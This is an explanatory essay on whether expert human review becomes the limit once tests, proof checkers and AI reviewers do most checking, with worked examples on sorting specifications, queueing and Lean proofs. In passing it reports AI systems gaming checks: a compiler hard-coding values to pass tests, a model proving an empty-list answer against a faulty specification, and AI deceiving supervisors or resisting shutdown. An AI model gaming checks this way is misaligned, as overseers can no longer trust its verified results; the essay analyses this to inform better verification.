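# Expert review as the bottleneck when machines do the checking

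## What machine checks settle and what they leave to people

In expert review, someone qualified to judge a piece of work examines it before other people rely on it. Engineers review one another's code, and journals and conferences ask experts, called referees, to assess research papers. Programs now do a growing part of this work by running tests, checking proofs step by step and commenting on drafts. Meanwhile, AI systems write code, proofs and papers faster than anyone can read them. *Machine verification* is checking that a program does without human judgment. *Residual judgment* is what a person must still decide after every automated check has passed. Few people in any field are qualified to make those decisions, and researchers and engineers disagree over whether these experts' time will limit how much new work everyone else can safely accept.

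### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

A test suite is a collection of inputs with expected results. A program runs the code on each input and reports any mismatch. A pass shows only that the code behaved acceptably on those inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, so a suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, observe that tests can typically reveal bugs but not prove there are none, and cite a security hole in Bash, a Unix command shell, that went unnoticed for 25 years. Tests are even weaker evidence when whatever writes the code can tailor it to pass them. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a C compiler, built by AI agents, that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

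A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code. A small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. For software, the statement is a formal specification, which sets out in a precise language what the program is supposed to do. It usually has a precondition (which inputs it covers) and a postcondition (what must be true of the output). An accepted proof covers every input that the precondition admits, including those nobody thought to test. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model does little harm by producing nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. But the proof can't establish whether the specification matches what anybody wanted, because it shows only that the program meets the specification.

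An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a piece of work and returns comments, a score or a verdict. It can assess qualities that tests and proofs don't cover, such as whether an argument is clear, but its assessment is an opinion. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications, many of which language models had translated from one programming language into another. They had a model compare each translation with its source, which catches crude failures such as a demanding postcondition turned into one that is always true. When they read a random sample themselves, they found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some of the faults were already in the human-written originals, so comparing the translations with their sources would not reveal them.

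### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that for every input list, the output must be in ascending order, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order. The proof takes a line or two, and the kernel correctly accepts it even though the program is useless.

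The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. Even this condition is easy to get slightly wrong. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3].

| What the specification requires | A wrong program that still passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns nothing | [ ] |
| Order, and the same length as the input | Returns a row of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
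| Order, and the same values, ignoring repeats | Drops the repeats | [1, 3] |
| Order, the same length, and the same values, ignoring repeats | Drops the repeats, then pads with the smallest value | [1, 1, 3] |
| Order, and each value exactly as often as in the input | None | |

The last row fully specifies sorting for numbers, since a given collection of numbers has only one ascending order. *Theory Sort*, an entry in a public archive of proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, defines sorting by exactly this pair of conditions. The pair is not enough for records. If two customers share a surname, a list sorted by surname may put either one first, and the choice may matter a good deal to a user who had already arranged the list by date.

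A person can notice the gap without being able to prove theorems. They need to know what sorting is for (someone who hands over a hundred names wants a hundred names back), be fluent enough to read the formula, and have the habit of asking what is the least a program could do and still satisfy it. None of this is available to the checker. As *SpecRL* (2026) explains for the verification language Dafny, the verifier confirms that a program meets its specification. It does not confirm that the specification excludes outputs the program could never produce, so a specification that every program satisfies will always pass.

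The mistake is common. *OESPA* (2013), a paper on the theory of programming, warned that order alone "may be taken, by many" as a specification of sorting. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs, illustrates the technique with a sorting test that checks only order, so a program that always returned the empty list would pass.

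Bursuc and colleagues found an AI system exploiting a faulty specification. The task, taken from an earlier benchmark, was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification was meant to rule out duplicates, but it was badly worded: an item is in the output exactly when it is in the input *and* occurs once in the output. An empty output satisfies this condition because both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every item. The model returned the empty list and proved it correct. A sound specification would separate the two requirements, so that an item is in the output exactly when it is in the input, and no item occurs twice in the output. A comment in the file gave a sample input whose expected output has six numbers. Running that example would have exposed the fault, which is a good reason to keep tests alongside proofs.

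Specifications can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives the example of a program that must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or print -1 if the number is absent. One faulty postcondition accepts only positions where the number occurs, so it rejects the correct answer -1. People notice that kind of error quickly because a correct program fails the check. A faulty precondition for the same program requires every item to be strictly larger than the last, which excludes lists with repeats. This error is much harder to notice because the proof still succeeds, but it covers fewer inputs than users will supply.

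### How people review code and papers

At Google, an engineer who proposes a code change uploads it with a description, deals with any automated comments and sends it to one or more colleagues for review. They comment and the engineer revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the code base agrees that the change belongs there. Someone trained in the conventions of the programming language confirms that the code follows them. Often one person gives all three. Google values the process more for keeping code understandable as the code base grows than for checking that it is correct.

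In Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a person decides whether to accept each pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) after the kernel has confirmed every proof in it. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib* that people still review these changes because there are usually several ways to design a piece of the library, and they differ vastly in how easy they are to use. Anyone may comment, experienced reviewers can recommend acceptance, and a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, makes the final decision. Baanen and colleagues compare this arrangement to journal referees and editors.

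At a journal, an editor first decides whether to send a submission out for review, then invites referees, reads their reports and accepts, rejects or asks for revisions. Large computer science conferences do the same work for many submissions at once, on a fixed schedule. In AISTATS's *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*, written for a 2026 conference on AI and statistics, an area chair identifies submissions to reject without review, helps to recruit and assign reviewers, organises their discussion after the authors have replied, and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs then discuss all proposed decisions with the heads of the programme. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave reviewers four weeks to review and authors five days to respond, and scheduled its decisions for about three months after the reviews were due. Referees advise, but according to NeurIPS's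 *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the area chairs' judgment in weighing the reviews largely determines the programme.

### Four judgments that remain

Suppose a colleague now submits the sorting program to a shared library, with the complete specification and a proof that the kernel accepts. Someone must still judge the specification's *faithfulness*, meaning whether it matches what its author meant. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners of software verification. One said that after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good", and another found specifications harder to understand than the code. Practitioners check specifications by reading them, comparing them with documentation or trying them on concrete cases.

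Whether a specification is faithful to a settled intention is a technical question with a right answer, but choosing the intention may not be. For example, a program could sort a hospital's waiting list by urgency or by date of arrival, and no proof can determine which it should use. De Moura makes this point about medical devices and voting systems, whose specifications encode values. Writing a specification in formal language makes such choices explicit, but people still have to debate them.

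A faithful, correct sorting function may still be unwelcome if the library already has one, or if the new one takes its input in a form that nothing else uses. Code owners at Google and maintainers at Mathlib judge whether a piece of work fits and is worth having, as does a referee who finds a paper correct but dull. Their judgment is partly a technical forecast about upkeep and partly a preference about what deserves space and attention. Experts who agree on all the facts can differ over that preference.

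*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by engineers who work with proof checkers, describes several ways in which a passed check can mislead. A proof may rest on an added axiom, an assumption that the checker takes as given. Extra code may change what familiar notation means, or a bug may let the checker accept a proof of something false. An honest mathematician would rarely run into these problems, but an AI system rewarded in training for getting past the checker might well find them. Whether to trust the checker is a technical question with technical remedies. For instance, the developers of Lean (2026) host independently written kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

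Finally, a person or an institution has to answer for the result. If a patient waits too long because the program lost a record, the family will want an explanation, and a kernel cannot be held legally responsible. Good records let people find out who approved what. Whether the author, the approver or the company that supplied the AI tool ought to bear the blame is a question of law and fairness that better checking would not settle.

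### Reviewers, hours and the ability to find errors

Discussions of a shortage of experts tend to conflate how many reviewers there are, how many hours they have and how well they detect errors. In an invented example, thirty reviewers have four hours a week each, and a specification takes two hours to read, so they review sixty a week. Six of the sixty have a fault like the missing condition, and reviewers catch such faults half the time, so three faulty specifications pass each week. If thirty more reviewers join with the same hours but have never learned to try the empty list, they miss all six faults in their own sixty specifications. The number of specifications reviewed doubles, but the number of faulty approvals rises from three to nine a week.

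The newcomers did not add *verification capacity*, the ability of the available people to detect a given kind of error. This capacity varies by kind of error and probably falls when reviewers hurry. A second reader for each specification would cut the original three misses to an average of one and a half if the two readers' oversights were independent, but would not reduce them if both readers overlooked the same errors.

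Real figures are usually headcounts. Kleppmann offers a "wild guess" that a few hundred people in the world know how to write the proofs that large verified systems have needed. But AI systems are taking over that job, and the figure gives little idea of how many people could spot a weak specification. Mathlib had about 30 maintainers in 2025 and about 1,500 open pull requests, or fifty each. Some of those requests were waiting for their authors rather than a reviewer, but most of the maintainers also had teaching, administration or students to supervise, and each knew only some areas of mathematics. Conferences use expert hours at a steadier rate. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which govern reviewing for conferences on language technology, call for three reviews and a summary review of every paper, so a thousand extra submissions mean four thousand more pieces of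 expert writing.

### Whether expert time becomes the limit

People who supervise AI systems face the same problem, because their reading speed and skill stay roughly fixed while the work grows in volume and difficulty. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. They try to get more supervision out of each human hour, for example by having one AI system criticise another's work or by breaking a long task into parts that a person can judge. Formal proof is another candidate. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) takes Fermat's Last Theorem as the model case. The theorem's proof is beyond most readers but its statement is short, so a person can check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem while the kernel checks everything else. How widely this approach applies depends on how much of what people want from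 AI systems can be expressed in a statement they can read.

People hold four views on what will happen as machine verification improves. Some expect expert review to become the bottleneck, because when work is easy to produce and check, the slowest step is the judgment that only a few people can provide. Others think people will need to read only the specification, which takes so much less effort than reading the work itself that existing experts could cover much more. A third group thinks AI reviewers can make the remaining judgments too, which would remove most of the need for scarce human time. A fourth group favors rules and incentives, such as caps on submissions, rewards for careful reviewing and liability for careless approval, to keep the demand for review within what experts can supply.

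## The case that expert review becomes the limit

People who expect expert review to become the bottleneck argue that producing work with AI gets cheaper every year as computers and models improve, while the judgment that remains after machine checking still takes experienced people's time. If the cost of production keeps falling and the cost of judgment hardly changes, judging a piece of work will eventually cost more than producing it, and the supply of experts will limit how much of the output anyone can rely on. This concern has also been raised within the companies that build these systems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policy.

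### Two costs that move at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) They treat the economy as a long list of tasks and give each task two costs. The first is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

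Difficulty here means roughly how much one would have to measure to do a task well. Knowledge includes published science and firms' private data. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage of a person who could do it. Computing power and knowledge both grow, so firms automate more and more tasks.

The other cost is what it takes to verify the result:

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until an error would show ÷ checker's experience

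An error can take anywhere from milliseconds to show, for a mistyped line of code, to years, for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues multiply by this full delay when they calculate the cost of verification, even if reading the work takes only an afternoon, because someone has to be responsible for the work until an error would show. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced reviewer can often foresee a failure instead of waiting for it. A task is affordable to verify if the cost stays within a budget, defined as the most that anyone would pay to have the task checked.

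The second formula does not include computing power. More experienced checkers would help, but their pay may rise faster than their speed. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour would need two hours to find an error, so the check costs $200. An expert with twice the experience would need one hour, but if such people are scarce enough to earn $300 an hour, the check costs $300, which is more than a client with a $250 budget could pay. Experienced checkers might also become rarer if machines take over the work that juniors used to learn from.

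The two thresholds divide all tasks into four regimes.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do the work and people can confirm it | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do the work and nobody can afford to confirm it |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work and others must take it largely on trust |

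Progress in AI moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but not from right to left. Catalini and colleagues define the *verifiable share* as the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. They prove that as computing power grows without limit, this share can rise only to the fraction of tasks that people could afford to check anyway. If that fraction is 40%, the other 60% of tasks end up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

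They cite the history of AI products as support. The first to sell widely were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. That fits the model, although these products may have sold first simply because early systems did those tasks well.

The model leaves open how much human checking there will be. Once a program can do a check, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as execution, so whatever they still call verification is human by definition. Whether this residual judgment stays large or shrinks to very little is an empirical question.

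### Why unchecked work gets used anyway

Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will keep automating beyond the Safe Industrial Zone. In their model, a firm automates whenever the machine costs less than the worker. The cost of verification isn't part of that comparison and matters only when the firm considers what a failure would cost.

Suppose a check costs $300 and would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The check is worth $1,000 to society, and a firm that had to bear the entire loss would pay for it. But if customers and the public would bear four fifths of the loss, the firm expects to lose only $200 by skipping the check, which is less than the check costs. It will still use the unchecked work as long as it earns more than $200 from doing so. Competition also discourages checking, because buyers often cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, and unchecked work is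 cheaper.

The resulting harm falls largely on outsiders, and Catalini and colleagues call it the "Trojan Horse" externality. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of machine work, the share people cannot verify, and the degree to which the machines have drifted from what people wanted. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it unverifiable and a drift of 10%, the harm is 60 units. This work looks like any other output until the errors surface. One of their examples is a code base that passes every functional test but depends on a vulnerable component.

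Without drift, unverified work would do no harm in this model. Catalini and colleagues assume that drift gets worse as machines outpace human checking. They cite experiments in which AI systems deceived their supervisors or resisted being shut down. These experiments make the assumption reasonable, but they don't show how fast drift would grow across an economy.

Experts concentrate on fields such as medicine, finance and defence, where those responsible for a failure have a lot to lose. Elsewhere, people read samples. If experts can read 60 items a week and weekly output rises from 60 to 6,000, they go from reading everything to reading 1%. A good sample still shows roughly how often the work is faulty, but it misses most of the faulty items, which is a serious drawback if a single one can do great damage.

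### How many reviews each valid result costs

In the model, the price of a check doesn't depend on how many checks people have to make. Catalini and colleagues raise a shortage of hours only in the surrounding discussion, where they observe that someone who can judge one AI agent's work may not have time to judge a hundred. Their claim that economic value remains "strictly capped" by verification is stronger than their equations support. Output in the model keeps rising with verified machine work even when human time stays fixed, though by less and less. If the two inputs had equal weight, and machines did nearly all the routine work, a hundredfold increase in verified machine work would raise effective labour tenfold. Fixed human time therefore slows growth heavily in the model but doesn't cap it, and finding a cap requires counting reviews.

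Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work through the arithmetic of expert review for research problems where no program can determine whether a solution is right. They take up a warning from the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), who, as they report, objects in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them shift a lot of work onto other researchers. In the setting Nie, Ye and colleagues study, an AI system generates candidate solutions, an automated filter rejects some, and experts review the rest. They propose their own filter, but the arithmetic is the same for any filter.

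Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid. The filter's true-rejection rate *T* is the share of invalid candidates that it correctly rejects, and its false-rejection rate *F* is the share of valid candidates that it wrongly rejects. Out of *N* candidates, *pN* are valid, and *pN*(1 − *F*) of those get through. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are invalid, and (1 − *p*)*N*(1 − *T*) of those get through as well. Experts review everything that gets through. Dividing the total by the number of valid results retained gives

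reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidates are valid, and a filter wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, leaving 95. If the filter catches 60% of the 1,900 invalid candidates, the other 760 also reach the experts, who then do 855 reviews to find the 95 valid results, or 9 reviews per valid result. If it catches 90%, only 190 invalid candidates get through, and the experts do 3 reviews per valid result.

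Now suppose the same 100 valid results are among 20,000 candidates, so that *p* is 0.005. The filter that catches 90% of invalid candidates lets 1,990 of them through, and experts must do about 22 reviews for each valid result.

| Share of candidates that are valid | No filter | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 0.9 | *T* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 85 | 22 | 3 |

*Reviews per valid result retained. The filters wrongly reject 5% of valid candidates.*

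If valid results become ten times rarer among candidates, a filter has to cut the share of invalid candidates it lets through to about a tenth to keep the experts' load the same. Valid results may well become rarer, because anyone can now generate and submit a guess with almost no effort. Better AI models have the opposite effect, and it is hard to say in general which effect will be larger.

The number of expert reviews per valid result does not fall below 1 in either case. Filters remove wasted reviews, but each valid result still needs its own review. If the available experts can manage sixty reviews a week, they can approve at most sixty valid results a week, even with a perfect filter. This minimum matters more as AI improves, because wasted reviews disappear while more valid results wait for a reader. It depends on the rule that experts review whatever the filter passes, so it would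 not apply to someone who trusted the filter enough to drop that rule.

The formula also treats every review as equal and every reviewer as infallible. Real reviews vary greatly, as a Google DeepMind team found when it set an AI system to work on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed the system's own verifier, and people could give 200 of these a definite grade. Of those 200, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a misworded problem or an unintended reading of a term, and many were trivial. People therefore graded about 3 answers for each technically correct one and about 15 for each one that answered the intended question, a roughly fivefold difference that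 depends on what counts as "valid".

To save its specialists time, the team first had other mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant area, cut the pool to 27 candidates. The specialists then examined about two candidates for each useful result. The slowest part of the project was the final step, checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Filtering doesn't remove the need for this check, which can take longer than all the other reviews combined.

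A proof checker doesn't remove the need for expert review either. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with complete Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people must audit came to 55.6 kilobytes, 379 times less. Those statements contained 218 new definitions, whereas mathematicians normally rely on definitions that the community has already vetted. Four weeks later, people were still disputing whether one of the ten formal statements meant what it was claimed to mean. El Louadi concludes that the reading is short but only an expert can do it. This is good evidence that some expert work remains, but weaker evidence of a bottleneck, since 55.6 kilobytes is only about twenty pages of text.

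### What happens as a queue fills up

Whether a few reviews per result is too many depends on how fast results arrive. If an expert can finish ten reviews a week and eleven papers come in, the backlog grows by one paper every week. After a year, the backlog is 52 papers and a new arrival waits more than five weeks. After two years, both have doubled. The backlog keeps growing because the expert never has spare time to catch up. Making more room for waiting papers does not help. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *The Final Bottleneck*, compares it to building a bigger bathtub to stop an overflow.

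Trouble begins before arrivals reach capacity, because papers arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Let λ be the average number of papers arriving each week, μ the average number the expert could finish, and *W* the average time in weeks from arrival to decision. On average there are λ*W* papers on the expert's desk. (If two arrive each week and each stays for three weeks, there are six.) A new paper has to wait for those and then for its own review, which makes λ*W* + 1 reviews, each taking 1/μ weeks. So *W* = (λ*W* + 1)/μ, which simplifies to

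*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

This is the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times. For an expert who can finish ten reviews a week, it gives these averages:

| Papers arriving per week | Share of time the expert is busy | Papers on the desk | Time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 1 working day |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 week |
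| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The wait rises steeply near capacity because the expert needs spare time to clear papers that happen to arrive together. At 9.5 papers a week, the expert has time for only half a review more, so five extra papers take ten weeks to clear. Earlier idle time can't be used to clear them. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review begins would halve, but it would still rise steeply near capacity. A journal whose experts are 90% busy may seem to be coping well, but a 10% rise in submissions would multiply its delays by ten.

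Several reviewers who share one queue do better, since they are less likely to all be busy at once. Specialisation reduces that advantage. At Mathlib, changes in one area of mathematics can pile up while a maintainer who works in another has time to spare.

People rarely let a backlog grow forever. OpenClaw, an open-source AI project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote about it. He points out that after a while many requests no longer fit the code, and the contributors may have lost interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. A backlog may therefore stop growing only because contributors have given up or maintainers have turned them away.

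On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton call this pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue, as they did in a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, all of which takes human attention. They think flooding the literature guarantees that mathematicians won't keep up. But mathematicians could eventually clear a single burst of any size if later manuscripts arrived more slowly than they could review them. They would fall behind permanently only if releases kept coming faster than they could absorb them, or if they felt obliged to read everything.

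### What scientists report

The best survey evidence so far comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

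Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking still gains five and a quarter hours, so checking reduces the benefit without cancelling it.

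The survey supports the general idea that speeding up one stage of work moves the bottleneck to a later one, but it provides much less evidence about expert review. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, that nearly a quarter of the scientists placed their constraint in physical experiments or data collection. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A biologist with a hundred predicted proteins needs laboratory time more than another opinion. More equipment and automated laboratories could at least partly relieve that shortage without adding any experts.

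Laboratories do need expert judgment to choose which hypotheses to test. They may have to choose between a hypothesis that is easy to test but of little interest and one that is expensive to test, uncertain and potentially important. A growing backlog makes that choice harder. But the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, so nobody knows how many deserve a test, although Codreanu suspects that many do. If most are poor, little would be lost by leaving them untested. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

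### If work ships without review

A sceptic could argue that if expert time were the limit, work would pile up waiting for review, and much of it doesn't. Developers merge code that nobody else has reviewed, researchers post proofs before any referee has seen them, and output keeps rising. On this view, people skip review when it becomes inconvenient, so it cannot limit their output.

The reply is that expert time limits how much work others can rely on with good reason, even if more work than that gets released. Catalini and colleagues predict that output will rise while checking stays scarce, and that the harm from unchecked work will come later and often fall on someone else. They cite Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued homes. The missing judgment did not hold the business back while the errors stayed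 hidden. The example shows that such harm can be delayed, but it doesn't show that more expert reviewers would have caught the problem in time.

How much the objection matters depends on the field. A program starts running as soon as someone merges it, and it may work well without any expert reading it. In mathematics, as DeMillo and Lipton argue, posting a result is different from submitting it to the community's scrutiny. Cohn holds that academic mathematics aims at understanding and that answers alone are not its main value. If he is right, a correct proof that nobody has understood gives mathematicians only part of what they wanted, and releasing it sooner does not supply the rest. Someone who needs only the answer, say for a calculation, has much less reason to wait for an expert to read the proof.

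This reply risks making the view untestable. If a backlog counts as evidence of a bottleneck, and the absence of a backlog counts as evidence that people are skipping review, then nothing could count against the view. A testable version would have to predict that work which skips expert review turns out worse than similar work that experts have examined, by enough to matter. If the unreviewed work did just as well, the experts would not have been catching much, and a shortage of them would matter little. A fair comparison would also have to separate careful review from rubber-stamping, because approvals from people who have not examined the work add nothing to verification capacity.

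## The case that people need only read the specification

The claim that every valid result requires at least one expert review assumes that the expert reads the work itself. Miranda, Kleppmann and de Moura think much of that reading is unnecessary. If a program can check the proof, which is the long part, a person has to read only the short statement of what it proves. Miranda calls checking that a formal statement matches the intended one "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof. Kleppmann imagines programmers ignoring AI-written code as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

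### A one-line statement with 13 million lines of proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, the plan for a project to formalise the theorem (write its statement and proof in Lean), remarks that the Greek mathematician Diophantus could have understood this statement about 1,800 years ago. The proof is much harder to understand. Andrew Wiles presented one in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it. Two months later a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year trying to close. The published proof was 129 pages long.

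Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how its Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person five months to read at one line a second, day and night. The statement fits on one line: for every natural number *n* of at least 3, and all non-zero natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Anyone who knows school algebra and a little Lean can compare this statement with Fermat's claim.

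The comparison still takes care. Suppose the Lean statement were that for all positive *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ differs from *c*ⁿ for some *n* of at least 3, rather than for every such *n*. This statement uses the same symbols as Fermat's, but its proof takes only a few lines. If the two sides were equal at *n* = 3, *c* would be larger than *a* and *b*, so (*a*/*c*)⁴ + (*b*/*c*)⁴ would be less than 1 and the two sides would differ at *n* = 4. The kernel would accept this proof, and a hasty reader might believe that it settled Fermat's problem. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all.

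### The proof that exhausted its referees

Mathematicians had a reason to try this division of labour long before language models could write proofs. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual stack of oranges in a shop, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined roughly 300 pages of argument with very large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a dozen referees. After about four years they were 99% certain that the proof was right but could not certify it, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

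Hales wanted to convince the world that the proof was correct, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) puts it, and organised a large team to formalise it. They finished in 2014. Someone who doubts the result can now leave the proof to a machine and examine the final statement. It concerns any set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1. For each such set there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1,

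number of points within distance *r* of the origin ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Few people would recognise this formula as a statement about stacking oranges. A sphere of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of a sphere of radius 1, so dividing both sides by *r*³ gives roughly the share of space that the small spheres fill. That share is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and the second term, which allows for spheres near the boundary, shrinks towards zero as *r* grows. A mathematician can work through this in minutes, whereas the referees had spent years on the proof without becoming certain it was correct. The main drawback was that Hales's team took about a decade to formalise the proof, but AI has now removed much of that work.

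### Statements, definitions and axioms

A formal statement is only as clear as the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem needs little beyond whole numbers, addition and powers. The Riemann hypothesis is nearly as short to state in Lean, but it concerns the zeta function. An infinite sum defines this function for some inputs, and a reader has to trust or inspect the way mathematicians extend it to others.

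Mathlib makes such trust reasonable because experts have audited its definitions. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a talk by a mathematician who works on the library, gives a count of about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. A theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms needs little further reading, but someone has to read each new definition that a theorem introduces, which is why the 218 new definitions in OpenAI's August release took so much work to audit.

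A statement may also contain an assumption that its author has not proved. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Within a week the company Logical Intelligence had formalised the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a Mathlib maintainer, describes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) how he and a colleague examined the result. The Lean theorem established the counterexample only on the assumption that a certain deep theorem of number theory holds, and proving that theorem takes more than a hundred pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a newer model to produce a 1.2-million-line version without that assumption. The kernel could accept both versions, but a reader could tell from their statements which one relied on the assumption.

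Finally, the reader has to know which axioms the proof uses, and Lean can list them. For a shorter disproof of the same conjecture, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a one-sentence theorem and then lists Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat different objects as one when a chosen relation makes them equivalent. Any other entry in the list would need an explanation, and a gap the author had filled with a placeholder would also show up there.

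### Comparator, Palomar and Hex

Comparator is a program that does the mechanical part of this reading. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to test whether AI systems could prove or disprove 68 open conjectures. It takes a statement that people have vetted and a submission that nobody trusts, and compiles each in a sandbox, where the submission cannot tamper with the verdict. It accepts the submission only if

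- the theorem proved is identical to the vetted one, including every definition it depends on;
- the proof uses no axioms beyond those permitted, in this case the standard three;
- the whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch.

An AI system therefore can't succeed by proving a similar but easier theorem, or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and whoever vetted the statement. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public collection, and an AI pipeline translated the other 18. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, checked each translation against the original.

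Five AI systems each attempted all 68 conjectures, and nobody had to read any of the 340 attempts to learn whether it had succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project that accepts proofs in ordinary prose. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions to that project, with two or three referees for each, and the refereeing must be repeated for every new AI system. When many attempts share one vetted statement, experts can do fewer than one review per valid result. That advantage disappears if AI systems choose their own theorems, since someone must then read every new statement. First Proof's referees also judged novelty and exposition, which Comparator does not assess.

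The Palomar registry lets mathematicians share the reading. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, runs it. The registry takes each claim from a fixed version of its source files, checks the proof, and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. Fixing the version matters because a later change to a definition could alter a theorem's meaning without changing its wording. A mathematician from another field can use the result without repeating the audit, provided the earlier readers were careful.

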